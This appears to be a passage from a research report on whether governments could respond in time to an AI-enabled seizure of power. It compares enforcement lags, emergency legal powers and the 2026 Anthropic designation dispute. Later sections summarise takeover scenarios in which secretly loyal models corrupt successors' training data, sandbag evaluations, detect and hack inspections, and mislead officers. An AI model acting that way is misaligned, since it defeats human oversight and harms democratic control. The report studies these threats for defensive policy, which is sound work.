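Researchers have tried to get around this by looking for something that influences lobbying but should not otherwise affect enforcement. Lambert used a bank's distance from Washington and the number of offices it started with. Neither is ideal. The number of offices, for example, partly reflects size, and regulators may treat large banks differently for reasons unrelated to lobbying. Correia offers more persuasive evidence, finding that donations to politicians with power over the SEC had the largest effect. If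 connected companies were simply better run, it should matter much less which politicians they gave to.

Duchin and Sosyura ran a similar check on connections that should have been useless, such as donations to candidates who lost in 2008, and found that these had little effect on approvals. Connected firms also performed worse than others after receiving the money, which is evidence against the innocent explanation that lobbying helped officials identify sound firms. Lambert likewise found that banks that lobbied took more risk and earned lower returns, though he acknowledged that he could not entirely rule out that explanation.

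The cleanest test of political connections is *The politics of bailouts* (Vukovic 2021), which compared firms whose favoured politicians narrowly won election in 2008 with firms whose politicians narrowly lost. Luck largely decides such close elections, so the firms should otherwise be alike. A narrow win increased a firm's rescue money by about 13%. This is good evidence that connections can influence officials, but it concerns officials giving out money rather than enforcing rules. None of the enforcement studies has an equally convincing design.

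### Closer scrutiny but fewer penalties

Some evidence suggests that politically connected companies get more attention from regulators, not less. *Is the SEC captured?* (Heese, Khan and Ramanna, 2017) examined the letters that SEC staff send when they have questions about a company's annual report. Companies that made political donations had a 38.5% chance of getting such a letter, compared with 33.7% for similar companies that did not. The donors' letters also raised more issues, took longer to resolve and involved more senior staff.

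Heese and colleagues think staff probably treat political connections as a warning sign. If the letters lead companies to fix problems early, that would partly explain why connected companies face fewer penalties later. They also consider whether politics affects only enforcement, where politically appointed commissioners vote on each case. They object that this would not explain why connected companies get more letters, but politics could affect enforcement even if staff also treat connections as a warning sign.

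Steel's *Partisan bias in securities enforcement* supports that combination. Career staff can open an SEC investigation without a vote, and a company's party loyalties had little effect on whether they did. But when a change of president brought the agency's leadership closer to a company's politics, enforcement against that company became about 19% to 23% less likely. Connections therefore seem to interfere more with the decision to act than with recognition of the problem, although the 117-day delay in detecting fraud suggests they may affect both.

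Politics can also speed up enforcement against companies with few political allies. *The Political Economy of Anti-Bribery Enforcement* (Cohen and Li, 2024) found that American bribery cases against foreign companies became over 21% more likely before Senate elections. Cases against American multinationals based in the states holding those elections did not increase.

More recent events are harder to interpret. In January 2026, House Democrats accused the SEC of dropping more than a dozen cases against crypto companies that had supported Trump, according to *House Democrats Allege "Pay-To-Play" Corruption In SEC Crypto Retreat* (2026). They said the industry had donated at least $85 million to his campaign. But Trump had openly promised friendlier crypto rules, so the SEC might have dropped the cases even without the donations. A fair test would compare how often the SEC dropped cases against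 donors with how often it dropped them against crypto companies that gave nothing.

### FTX's donations and the letter to the SEC

FTX spent far more on politics than Enron did but got much less in return. Sam Bankman-Fried publicly gave about $40 million in the 2022 elections, mostly to Democrats, while another executive, Ryan Salame, gave more than $20 million to Republicans. Prosecutors later alleged that over $100 million of political donations had come from customers' deposits. Salame pleaded guilty to making illegal contributions.

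In March 2022, four Republican and four Democratic members of Congress wrote to the SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler, questioning whether the agency's requests for information were burdening crypto companies and discouraging innovation. Five of the eight had received donations from FTX employees, but this is weak evidence that the donations prompted the letter. The letter did not mention FTX, and the donations to the five were small, at most $11,600 each. Legislators who already liked crypto would have attracted such donations anyway.

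There is no good evidence that the letter delayed action against FTX. The first public warning about FTX's finances came almost eight months later, and no American regulator was inspecting the exchange that held the missing deposits. At most, the letter may have made the SEC more hesitant to question crypto companies in general. As with Enron, the political connections were no longer useful once the harm was public. The SEC sued Bankman-Fried a month after FTX collapsed, and the Justice Department prosecuted him under a Democratic administration, although he was one of the Democrats' largest donors.

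### What AI companies spend on politics

OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Without adjusting for inflation, that is somewhat more than the $2 million a year spent by the average lobbying company in Yu and Yu's data. Meta reported about $26 million, although much of that was for lobbying on subjects other than AI.

The companies and their leaders have put far more into elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, according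 to its filings.

By February 2026, Meta had committed about $65 million to its own political groups, mainly for state elections. That month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The group does not have to name its donors, so the public knows about the gift because Anthropic announced it. Official filings therefore understate what the industry spends.

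This money, like Enron's lobbying for exemptions, is mostly meant to influence future laws. But the companies don't all want the same laws, and Anthropic's money may partly offset Leading the Future's.

### A developer the government also depends on

If the studies apply to AI, a well-connected developer should expect as many questions from regulators' staff as its rivals get, but fewer formal orders and smaller penalties. It should also get public money more easily if it runs short. The AI Kill Switch Act could make party loyalty more important, because it would leave shutdown orders to presidential appointees, and Steel found bias at the stage where political appointees decide.

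Connections would still be a minor part of the delay in most cases. Companies that did not lobby kept their frauds hidden for 594 days on average. Even without political connections, an ordinary regulator would be too slow to stop an attempt to seize power that took weeks.

The studies are a poor guide to what officials would do if they believed an AI company was trying to seize power. They cover accounting fraud and weak banks, where a politician could help a company without personal danger. A legislator who had taken an AI developer's money would have little reason to protect the company while it was overthrowing Congress. The donations could matter more in the days before, when the evidence was still ambiguous and a friendly official could plausibly ask for more of it.

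They also do not measure dependence. If an army or a tax office runs on a developer's models, shutting the models down harms the government, so officials may hesitate even if the company has never donated to anyone. The FAA similarly relied on Boeing for expertise. Dependence does not guarantee protection, since the US government acted against Anthropic in 2026 while some of its agencies were using the company's models. But officials who wanted to stop a developer quickly would need to replace whatever its models were doing, and campaign-finance rules would not help them do that.

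## Legal powers to halt or take over a company at once

American law gives officials several powers that take effect against a company within hours, but most apply only to one kind of company, such as a bank, or only when a foreign owner is involved. The fastest powers usable against an American AI developer are probably ordinary warrants and court orders, which require evidence about particular people or conduct.

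### What American officials can already order

The speeds in this table assume that officials already have the evidence and want to act.

| Power | What it permits | Who decides | Speed | What a court can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraining order or asset freeze | Stop named conduct or lock up money | A judge, after an agency or another party applies | Hours | Lift it at any time; an order made without hearing the target normally lapses after 14 days |
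| Trading suspension | Stop trading in a company's securities for up to 10 business days | SEC | Hours | Review it, usually after it has ended |
| Search and arrest | Seize evidence and detain suspects | Usually a judge; police can make some arrests without a warrant | Hours | Release suspects, return property or exclude evidence |
| Safety grounding | Keep an aircraft model from flying | FAA | Hours | Suspend the order or set it aside |
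| Bank receivership | Take over a failing bank, then sell it or wind it up | The state or federal authority that chartered the bank | Overnight | Review the takeover afterwards, but rarely interrupt it |
| Dodd-Frank receivership | Do the same to other financial firms | Treasury secretary, after votes by the Federal Reserve and usually the FDIC | Days | Reject the takeover within 24 hours if the firm objects |
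| Foreign-investment review | Block or reverse a foreign purchase | President, on a committee's advice | Typically up to 15 weeks; interim orders sooner | Require a fair procedure, but not overrule the president's findings |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Block foreign-owned property and dealings with foreigners | President, after declaring an emergency | Hours | Block orders that go beyond the statute |
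| Defense Production Act | Make companies put government orders first | President, or an agency acting for the president | Days | Block orders that go beyond the statute |
| Export-control letter | Make one company get a licence before exporting | Commerce Department | Days | Very little |
| Supply-chain designation | Keep a supplier out of sensitive government systems | Defense secretary, for military systems | Days | Set it aside |

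Only the two receivership powers let officials run a company. The others stop a single activity or restrict who may deal with the company. Trump used the foreign-investment and emergency powers against TikTok in 2020, with little success.

Dodd-Frank's receivership power has an unusually fast court procedure. If the firm's board objects, the Treasury secretary asks a federal judge in Washington to approve the takeover, and the judge has 24 hours to decide, in secret, whether the secretary's main findings were arbitrary. If the judge misses the deadline, the takeover goes ahead. But the power applies only to firms that earn at least 85% of their revenue from financial activities, so it would not cover an AI developer.

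### The steel seizure of 1952

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike over pay. President Harry Truman feared this would leave soldiers short of weapons, so he ordered Charles Sawyer, the commerce secretary, to seize most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government.

| Date | Event | Days after the seizure |
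|---|---|---|
| 8 April 1952 | Truman orders the seizure, and the companies seek a judge's help that night | 0 |
| 9 April | A federal judge refuses a restraining order | 1 |
| 29 April | Another judge, David Pine, rules against the seizure | 21 |
| 30 April | An appeals court suspends Pine's injunction | 22 |
| 12–13 May | The Supreme Court hears the case | 34–35 |
| 2 June | The Supreme Court rules against Truman, 6 to 3 | 55 |

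In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Court held that the president can seize private property only with authority from Congress or the Constitution, and that Truman had neither. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected a general power to seize factories in labour disputes. The Defense Production Act of 1950 let the government take property for defence, but the government's lawyers called the Act's procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming".

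Congress let that power lapse in 1953. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* describes the present Act as a collection of separate powers, some narrow and some potentially broad, rather than the law for nationalising industry that some take it to be.

Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion now provides the usual test for presidential orders. Jackson argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when Congress has opposed it. If Congress has said nothing, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result may depend on events. Congress has neither granted nor refused the president a power to seize AI developers, so a seizure might fall into this zone. A president could then claim somewhat more authority than Truman had, but could not count on winning in court.

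The government kept control of the mills for most of the 55 days between the seizure and the ruling in *Youngstown*. The case is usually taught as a limit on the president, but it also shows that an unlawful order can work for weeks. The 1952 order worked because the steel companies' managers obeyed it while they sued. Officials who took over a company from people trying to seize power could not leave those people in charge, and would need their own engineers who understood its systems.

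### Britain's one-day steel law

In March 2025, British Steel, owned by the Chinese company Jingye, announced plans that could close its two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, the last in Britain that made steel from iron ore. Jingye said it was losing about £700,000 a day. According to the government, Jingye then refused to order enough coal and ore to keep the furnaces going. A blast furnace that cools down is very difficult and expensive to restart, so ministers had to act before that happened.

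The government recalled Parliament from its Easter break on Saturday 12 April. Both houses passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act that day, and it became law the same evening, 16 days after Jingye began consulting workers on closure. The Act lets a minister give orders to a steel company if steelmaking equipment is at risk of going out of use and the minister thinks it is in the public interest to keep it working. If the company disobeys, it commits a crime, and officials can enter the site, by force if necessary, and run the equipment themselves.

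The Act left ownership with Jingye but gave the government practical control. Officials secured fuel within days, and the furnaces kept running.

The United States would find this hard to match. A British government with a large majority controls what Parliament votes on, and British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. Even during the panic of 2008, Congress took 13 days to pass the bank rescue law. Scunthorpe was also an easy case in some respects, because ministers could see the problem coming, the workers supported them, and the government wanted the plant to keep operating as before.

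### The Dutch order over Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips for cars and electronics. The Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, feared that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving its technology and production out of Europe. On 30 September 2025, Karremans used the Goods Availability Act of 1952 for the first time, issuing an order that let him block or reverse company decisions for up to a year. The public learned of the order on 12 October.

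A court acted almost as quickly. On 1 October, three other Nexperia executives asked a specialist business court in Amsterdam to intervene, alleging among other things that Zhang had made Nexperia order far more material than it needed from a company he owned. The court suspended him that day and confirmed the suspension after a hearing the following week. This is probably the most useful precedent for an AI developer, because insiders supplied the evidence and the court removed one person without closing the company. OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware, where directors could ask a court for a similar emergency order.

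The minister's order went less well. Nexperia sent about 70% of its European-made chips to China for packaging, and on 4 October China stopped the finished chips from leaving the country. Nexperia's Chinese unit told its staff to ignore instructions from the Dutch headquarters. Carmakers ran short of parts, and Honda halted a factory in Mexico. China later began to allow some exports, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it. The court's suspension of Zhang remained in place.

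Karremans could act overnight because he had an old and very broad law to use, but it gave him no control over a factory in China. A government could face the same problem with an AI developer that rents computers in several countries, since managers abroad might keep those computers running.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In 2026, the US government moved very quickly against the AI developer Anthropic in a dispute over contract terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control, because it thought Claude was not reliable enough for these uses and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI.

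| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February 2026 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept |
| 27 February | President Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth tells military contractors to stop dealing with the company |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in San Francisco and Washington |
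| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocks the measures |
| 8 April | An appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend a parallel designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules the measures before her unlawful |
| 25 September | The Washington court upholds the parallel designation, 2 to 1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case |

Trump posted his order at 3:47 p.m., before Hegseth's deadline passed. Most of the agencies that formally cut off Anthropic did so within hours, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

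The statute Lin examined lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier if an adversary might sabotage or subvert a national security system. The secretary must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress. Pentagon rules also require a risk assessment by the department's intelligence chief. Hegseth announced the designation four days before signing it, and an official wrote the four-page memo justifying it during those four days. The government later conceded procedural errors.

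The government's reasoning also changed. The official who wrote the memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. The government did not contest Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future version. Lin noted that the official had emailed Anthropic the day after the designation to say that a contract was "very close". She concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, and that the Pentagon could have bought from someone else.

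The Washington court considered a similar designation under a different statute and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted Hegseth's argument that an "overly constrained" model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. In April, the same court had been reluctant to manage military purchasing during an active conflict in order to protect one company from financial harm, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

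The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's words described a narrower kind of threat.

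The Pentagon's haste weakened its legal case. Its lawyer told the Washington court that the Pentagon had skipped less intrusive measures because it had to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Lin found no sign of urgency. The two sides had been negotiating since the previous autumn, and the Pentagon gave its own staff 180 days to remove Claude.

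The episode is weak evidence that officials could stop a dangerous developer, because most of the measures only restricted what the government could buy. Anthropic could still train models, run them and sell them to the public. Hegseth's order to contractors came closest to halting the company. If all the contractors had obeyed it, Anthropic might have lost some of the cloud companies that run its models, because they also work for the military. But the government admitted in court that no statute supported the order.

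### Which powers would reach an AI developer

A robust system for overseeing frontier AI would almost certainly need new legislation, according to LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024). In the meantime, the memorandum lists the Defense Production Act, export controls and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) among the most promising existing laws. But writers for the legal publication Lawfare think courts would not accept stretching IEEPA to make American companies submit models for review, and that the Defense Production Act is an unlikely basis too.

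The two assessments are partly about different things, because overseeing a developer's foreign customers is easier to justify under these laws than controlling the developer itself. Lawfare's view seems more accurate for an emergency order against an American company. The emergency-powers law requires a threat that comes largely from abroad and lets the president block property in which foreigners have an interest. The president could not lawfully use it if the evidence showed only that American managers were misusing an American company's models.

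The Defense Production Act covers domestic companies, and its definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*. But it mainly lets the president demand work from them. Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions, and lawyers disagree about whether it can force a company to make a product it doesn't already make, as another Lawfare article explains. In theory, officials could claim most of a developer's computing power for the government, leaving little for anyone else. They would need to tie the order to national defence, and they would depend on the developer's staff to carry it out.

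Export controls are faster but cover less. The Commerce Department increasingly uses "is informed" letters, which impose licence requirements on specific exporters, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Such a letter could cut off a developer's foreign customers but would not restrict what its managers did at home. Suspending trading in a listed developer's shares would not stop its computers. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) found in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut power to an escaped AI system.

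The remaining option is ordinary criminal law, which applies to everyone. A judge can issue a warrant on probable cause, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe that someone has committed a crime or that a place contains evidence of one. A detailed sworn statement from one credible employee could be enough. Probable cause requires much less evidence than a conviction, and less than the SEC or the Federal Reserve usually gathered before acting in the earlier cases.

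Seditious conspiracy requires an agreement to use force against the government or the execution of its laws, so it might not cover a group that relied on blackmail or forged orders. Hacking and fraud laws would often fit better. If AI agents broke into government computers on a manager's instructions, for example, investigators would have a straightforward hacking case. If the agents had only gathered information or drafted plans so far, investigators might not be able to prove any crime.

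Arrests remove people but don't stop software that is already running, and a search warrant does not let the FBI manage a company. Prosecutors would also want a restraining order requiring the remaining staff to halt certain models. To get one, they would need a legal claim, such as an ongoing fraud, and evidence of imminent harm.

Lin's ruling suggests that officials could act without warning the company first if they showed a specific need for surprise. The government must normally give notice and a chance to reply before it labels a company a security risk. But it can freeze a suspected terrorist group's assets without notice, because the group could otherwise move the money. A developer's managers could copy a model to other computers just as easily. A judge would probably accept that as a reason to act without notice if officials put it in writing at the time, which the Pentagon did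 not do in Anthropic's case.

### How a fast power could be abused

A president who could seize any AI developer overnight could use that power to punish a critic or to take control of the country. Taking control is the worse danger, because the developer's models might give the president the means to do it. Jackson described the general problem with emergency powers in 1952, using Germany as his example. Its constitution after the First World War let the president suspend basic rights in an emergency, and governments used this power more than 250 times in 13 years. Hitler then persuaded the president to suspend those rights, and they were never restored. Jackson suspected that America's founders had left out such powers because they would "tend to kindle emergencies".

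The Anthropic case illustrates the lesser danger, although the courts disagree about it. If Lin is right, officials turned a law against sabotage on a company that had criticised them. Even if the Washington court is right that they used it lawfully, a company can still lose government business by refusing a demand. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the Washington ruling exposes American companies to punishment for saying no to the Pentagon, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that by July, members of Congress had added language to a defence bill that would forbid designating a domestic company for declining contract terms.

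People inside a company could also abuse a fast-acting legal power. With allies in government, they could get a rival developer shut down just when its models might help expose them. Criminals might also fake an order. A commentator quoted by Computer Weekly warned that the shutdown button proposed laws would require at every large AI company would be a valuable target for thieves and extortionists.

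Courts are slow to block government orders. Judges first blocked the steel seizure after 21 days and the measures against Anthropic after 27. An abusive order could achieve its purpose in that time. But the same delay would also give honest officials time to act against conspirators, even if their order was mistaken.

Requiring several officials to agree helps less than it might seem. Suppose that three must sign, and each has a one in ten chance of approving an improper order. If they judge independently, an improper order gets all three signatures once in 1,000 times. If all three do whatever the president wants, it gets through as often as it would with one. Signatures also have a cost. If each official would approve a justified order 90% of the time, three independent officials would all approve it only

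0.9³ ≈ 73%

of the time. A single judge whom the president cannot dismiss is probably a better check than several cabinet members whom the president can.

An official gains much less from halting a model than from taking it over. A power that only lets the government stop computers, and forbids it to use the models it has stopped, would therefore be far less tempting to someone planning a coup. A halt could still do harm, because hospitals and government agencies might depend on the same models.

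Congress could limit the damage from a bad order by having a halt take effect at once but lapse after three days unless a judge confirmed it. Under Dodd-Frank, by contrast, a takeover goes ahead if the judge does not rule. That default makes sense for a failing bank, but it would be dangerous if the officials giving the order could also keep the judge from ruling. If a halt lapsed without a ruling, however, conspirators inside a company would only have to disrupt the court for three days to escape it. Congress could reduce that risk by letting judges in several cities confirm the order.

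## Would a state act in time against an AI-enabled seizure of power?

A legal power to halt an AI developer's models overnight helps only if officials learn in time that they need to use it. An attempt to seize power might move from a covert phase to an open phase, in which the group visibly takes control, or it might succeed without an open phase.

### How AI could replace accomplices

Anyone who takes over a country today needs soldiers to obey, civil servants to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy running. Any of them can refuse or warn others. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in a 2025 Forethought report that very advanced AI could remove this protection.

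Leaders could replace their staff with AI workers loyal only to them. This could look innocent at first. A company might train an AI system to follow any legal instruction from its managers, because stricter rules would slow down the work. An army in a hurry might buy robots that obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority when the two conflict.

AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. A chief executive could tell the company's AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal, and each generation could pass the loyalty on to its successor. Eventually a ministry or an army might rely on one of these systems. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them.

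Finally, a few people could keep the most powerful systems for themselves. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a developer could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, each of which might do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. People with sole access to these copies could use them to hack the army's autonomous weapons, design their own weapons in secret, or plan better than their political opponents.

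In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that company insiders have exclusive access to their best models by default, whereas a head of state would have to interfere in the company to get it. He added that a head of state can demand loyal systems openly and claim a legitimate reason, while insiders have to hide a model's loyalty from everyone who might test it, possibly for years.

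### How long each phase might last

Forethought does not say how long either phase would take. The most detailed timetable comes from a fictional scenario, the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. In July 2027, the head of the leading American developer starts to fear that the government will take control of the company. He discusses this with an AI model that refuses no request and keeps no logs. In August, he persuades a few employees to give him extra access, on the pretext of a secret investigation into spies. Copies of the model then corrupt its successor's training data so that the successor secretly serves him.

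Later that year, the president sets up an oversight committee and takes away the executive's special access, but this makes no difference because the committee relies on the secretly loyal model for advice. Early in 2028, the president uses the Defense Production Act to give the company rival developers' computing power. The executive ends up as the real ruler behind an elected president, without staging a coup. In a comment on a copy of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* posted on the forum LessWrong, an author explained that an earlier draft included a military coup. The author dropped it because an AI capable of defeating the army could probably take power by less heavy-handed means.

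The decisive part of this covert phase lasts about two months, and there is no open phase. But the scenario relies on assumptions chosen to make the plot work: developers can give AI the goals they intend, nobody can reliably check what those goals are, one company leads its rivals by three to six months, and its chief executive wants power. Members of the team put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, provided that AI itself does not take over first. The range is wide because these are guesses.

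The danger from one company's lead depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. The blog Planned Obsolescence points out that the top developers have been within a few months of one another, a gap that matters little at the ordinary pace of research. If AI made research ten times faster, a three-month lead would be worth 30 months of progress at the old pace. Everyone else might then lack a system good enough to defend against the leader's.

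Forecasts of when this might happen vary. In a simple model with deliberately conservative assumptions, METR (2026) gives a median forecast that AI will do more than 99% of AI research by late 2032. In most of its simulations, research output grows 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. The more complicated AI Futures Project model on which it is based includes a faster path, with superintelligence arriving by about mid-2031. A later date would give governments more time to prepare, though they might have no more time to respond once an attempt began.

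### The eight cases compared

| Case | Recognition lag (days) | Decision lag (days) | Execution lag (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | 406 | 272, for a new law | None: Enron had already failed |
| 2008 crisis: mortgage rule | 0: Federal Reserve staff had drafted a remedy by 2001 | 1,376 | 444 |
| 2008 crisis: AIG rescue | Not measured | 1, from the downgrade | Almost none |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Less than 1 | Less than 1 | 126 |
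| Ant Group | Unknown | 10 from Ma's speech, or about 2 years from the first drafts of stricter rules | Same day |
| Didi | Unknown | 4, from the share listing | Almost none |
| TikTok | Unknown | Unknown | 1,995 |
| FTX, in the Bahamas | 7 | 1 | 2, for the local unit's tokens |
| Silicon Valley Bank | 972 | 493 | Same day |
| AI agent break-ins: OpenAI | 14 | No order in the next four months | None |

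The longest lag differed among the slow cases. Recognition took longest at Enron and Silicon Valley Bank, decision took longest for the mortgage rule, and execution took nearly all the time for the 737 MAX and TikTok. A reform that shortened only one lag would have helped with only some of these cases.

Most of the responses came late, whichever lag caused the delay. At Enron, in the mortgage market, with the 737 MAX, at FTX and at Silicon Valley Bank, governments acted effectively only after most of the damage was done. No order had been issued against the AI developers by early December 2026. Ant Group, Didi and TikTok are exceptions because officials acted on a harm they feared rather than one they had seen.

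The officials who acted fastest already had the legal power they needed, and most could use it without help from the company's staff. Acting without that help would be harder against an AI developer that runs its models in its own data centres.

The eight cases also don't include a company that was trying to replace the government and had millions of AI agents to help it hide the attempt, which is the hardest kind of deception for a state to deal with. Enron and Boeing withheld information from their regulators, but without that aim or that help.

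### The timing condition

Count the days from the moment the attempt becomes visible. Let *W* be the day of the first warning, which is negative if the warning comes during the covert phase. Let *T* be the day on which control becomes irreversible, meaning that police, soldiers, courts and voters together could no longer remove the group. With *R*, *D* and *E* for the three lags as before, the state succeeds only if

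*W* + *R* + *D* + *E* < *T*.

Suppose the open phase lasts three weeks (*T* = 21) and nobody has any warning before it begins (*W* = 0). The lags below come from the earlier cases.

| Response | *R* | *D* | *E* | Total | No earlier warning | Warning 60 days earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 17 days to spare | 77 days to spare |
| Middling | 14 | 10 | 5 | 29 | 8 days late | 52 days to spare |
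| Slow | 0 | 1 | 126 | 127 | 106 days late | 46 days late |

The fast state recognises the problem as quickly as the FAA did after Boeing's bulletin, decides as quickly as the Federal Reserve did over AIG, and carries out its order in two days, the time the Bahamas needed to move FTX's tokens. The middling state takes 14 days to recognise the attempt, as the attorneys general did after OpenAI's disclosure, and another ten to decide, as the Chinese authorities did after Ma's speech. It then takes five days to stop the models, which is how long OpenAI took to shut down its own research model in July 2026, even though it wanted to do so. The slow state repeats the response to the 737 MAX, in which the first order came within a day but failed. A state that repeated the response to Enron or Silicon Valley Bank would be slower still.

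With two months' warning, the middling state could act in time, but the slow one still could not. The warning helps only if officials act on it, and early evidence is usually weaker. The middling state would have 81 days in total and would need 15 of them to decide and execute, which leaves 66 for recognition. If officials waited for visible proof and then took their usual 14 days, recognition would take 74 days and the state would again be eight days late. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had a far longer warning and used up most of it before they recognised the problem.

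The result is even more sensitive to *T*. If the open phase lasted a single day, the fast state would fail too. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, control becomes more or less irreversible in August 2027, while the plot is still secret. *T* is then negative, so only a warning during the covert phase could help.

### Why the state might be late

During the covert phase, with no falling price or visible damage to alert them, officials would depend largely on what the company told them.

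Exercises with officials suggest that governments could respond badly. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. They also had no independent way to judge the model's risks and had to rely on its developer, which had an interest in playing down the problem. A developer whose leaders were plotting a coup would have an even stronger incentive to lie.

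Forethought warns that a secretly loyal model could help hide the company's capabilities from inspectors by deliberately doing badly in tests.

Officials might also respond to the wrong enemy. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an American exercise, run four times, in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. The responses they preferred if China was to blame were incompatible with those they preferred for terrorists or an AI agent outside anyone's control. Under the script, participants learned the source of the attack after about a week of game time, but real plotters could plant evidence to keep the question open for longer. *Responding to the Unknown*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a simulated crisis over very advanced Chinese AI in which teams also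 struggled to verify intelligence and choose a proportionate response.

These exercises are decent evidence of what officials think they lack. But the crises were invented and the American sessions lasted only two hours, so the exercises are a poor guide to how many days a real response would take.

Even officials who knew the truth might disagree about who could give orders. A company's leaders could say they were carrying out a government contract, and a friendly minister could back them up. If the president joined the plot, the plotters would hold most of the emergency powers. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a president who is not part of the plot takes bad advice and uses a lawful power to remove the company's last American competitors.

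### Soldiers and police are not regulators

Seven of the eight cases are about money, product safety or data, and the eighth is about break-ins that did little harm. An attack on the state would bring in the police, the intelligence services and the army. They can defend a parliament without first building a case for a judge, and the officials giving the orders would be in personal danger. When South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, legislators voted it down within three hours, and he withdrew it before dawn. The hardliners who tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991 gave up within three days.

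This is a good objection for the open phase. Nobody would need 14 days to recognise armed drones around a government building. Without that lag, the middling state needs 15 days and has six to spare. A security service would also probably decide in much less than ten days.

But security services often fail. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Such coups were rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect one another to be. In the AXRP interview, Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how a minority of an army can win. Few soldiers want to fight their own side, so most will back whoever they think is winning. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that the generals support them, or they gather the generals in a room and declare that everyone present has agreed. If nobody objects,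 each general concludes that the others support the coup.

AI could make this much easier. If most officers relied on the same AI adviser, whoever controlled it could tell all of them at once that resistance was hopeless. Davidson also thinks that secret control of about a tenth of an automated army might be enough, if the rest were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis.

Singh's account also suggests that a state could defend itself by having officials show quickly and believably that they are still in charge, as South Korea's legislators did by meeting and voting in public. Officials would need a communication channel that the company's models cannot read or imitate. The objection does not address the covert phase, when a police force or an army would have as little to respond to as a regulator.

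### What could slow an attempt or expose it

AI systems that think hundreds of times faster than people would still have to wait for factories, deliveries and machines. Forethought accepts that nobody can currently build a private army quickly or without being noticed. It thinks automated research and robot labour could change this, but somebody would first have to build the robots. In the AI Futures Project's timetable, robot factories spread only in late 2028, more than a year after the plot succeeds in secret.

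Hacking the army's weapons would be quicker, but it would work only if the army had already deployed many autonomous weapons. Governments decide whether to deploy such weapons, so they have some control over how fast a coup could be. Physical delays offer much less protection against a group that relies on persuasion, blackmail or good political advice.

Rival companies have the expertise and the motive to look for a plot. In the scenario, they demand to inspect the leader's model and the government agrees, but the model recognises the tests and hacks the equipment. The government then dismisses the rivals as envious. This outcome depends on how far the leader is ahead. If several developers had models of similar ability, a hidden loyalty would be much harder to conceal, and no company could easily act alone.

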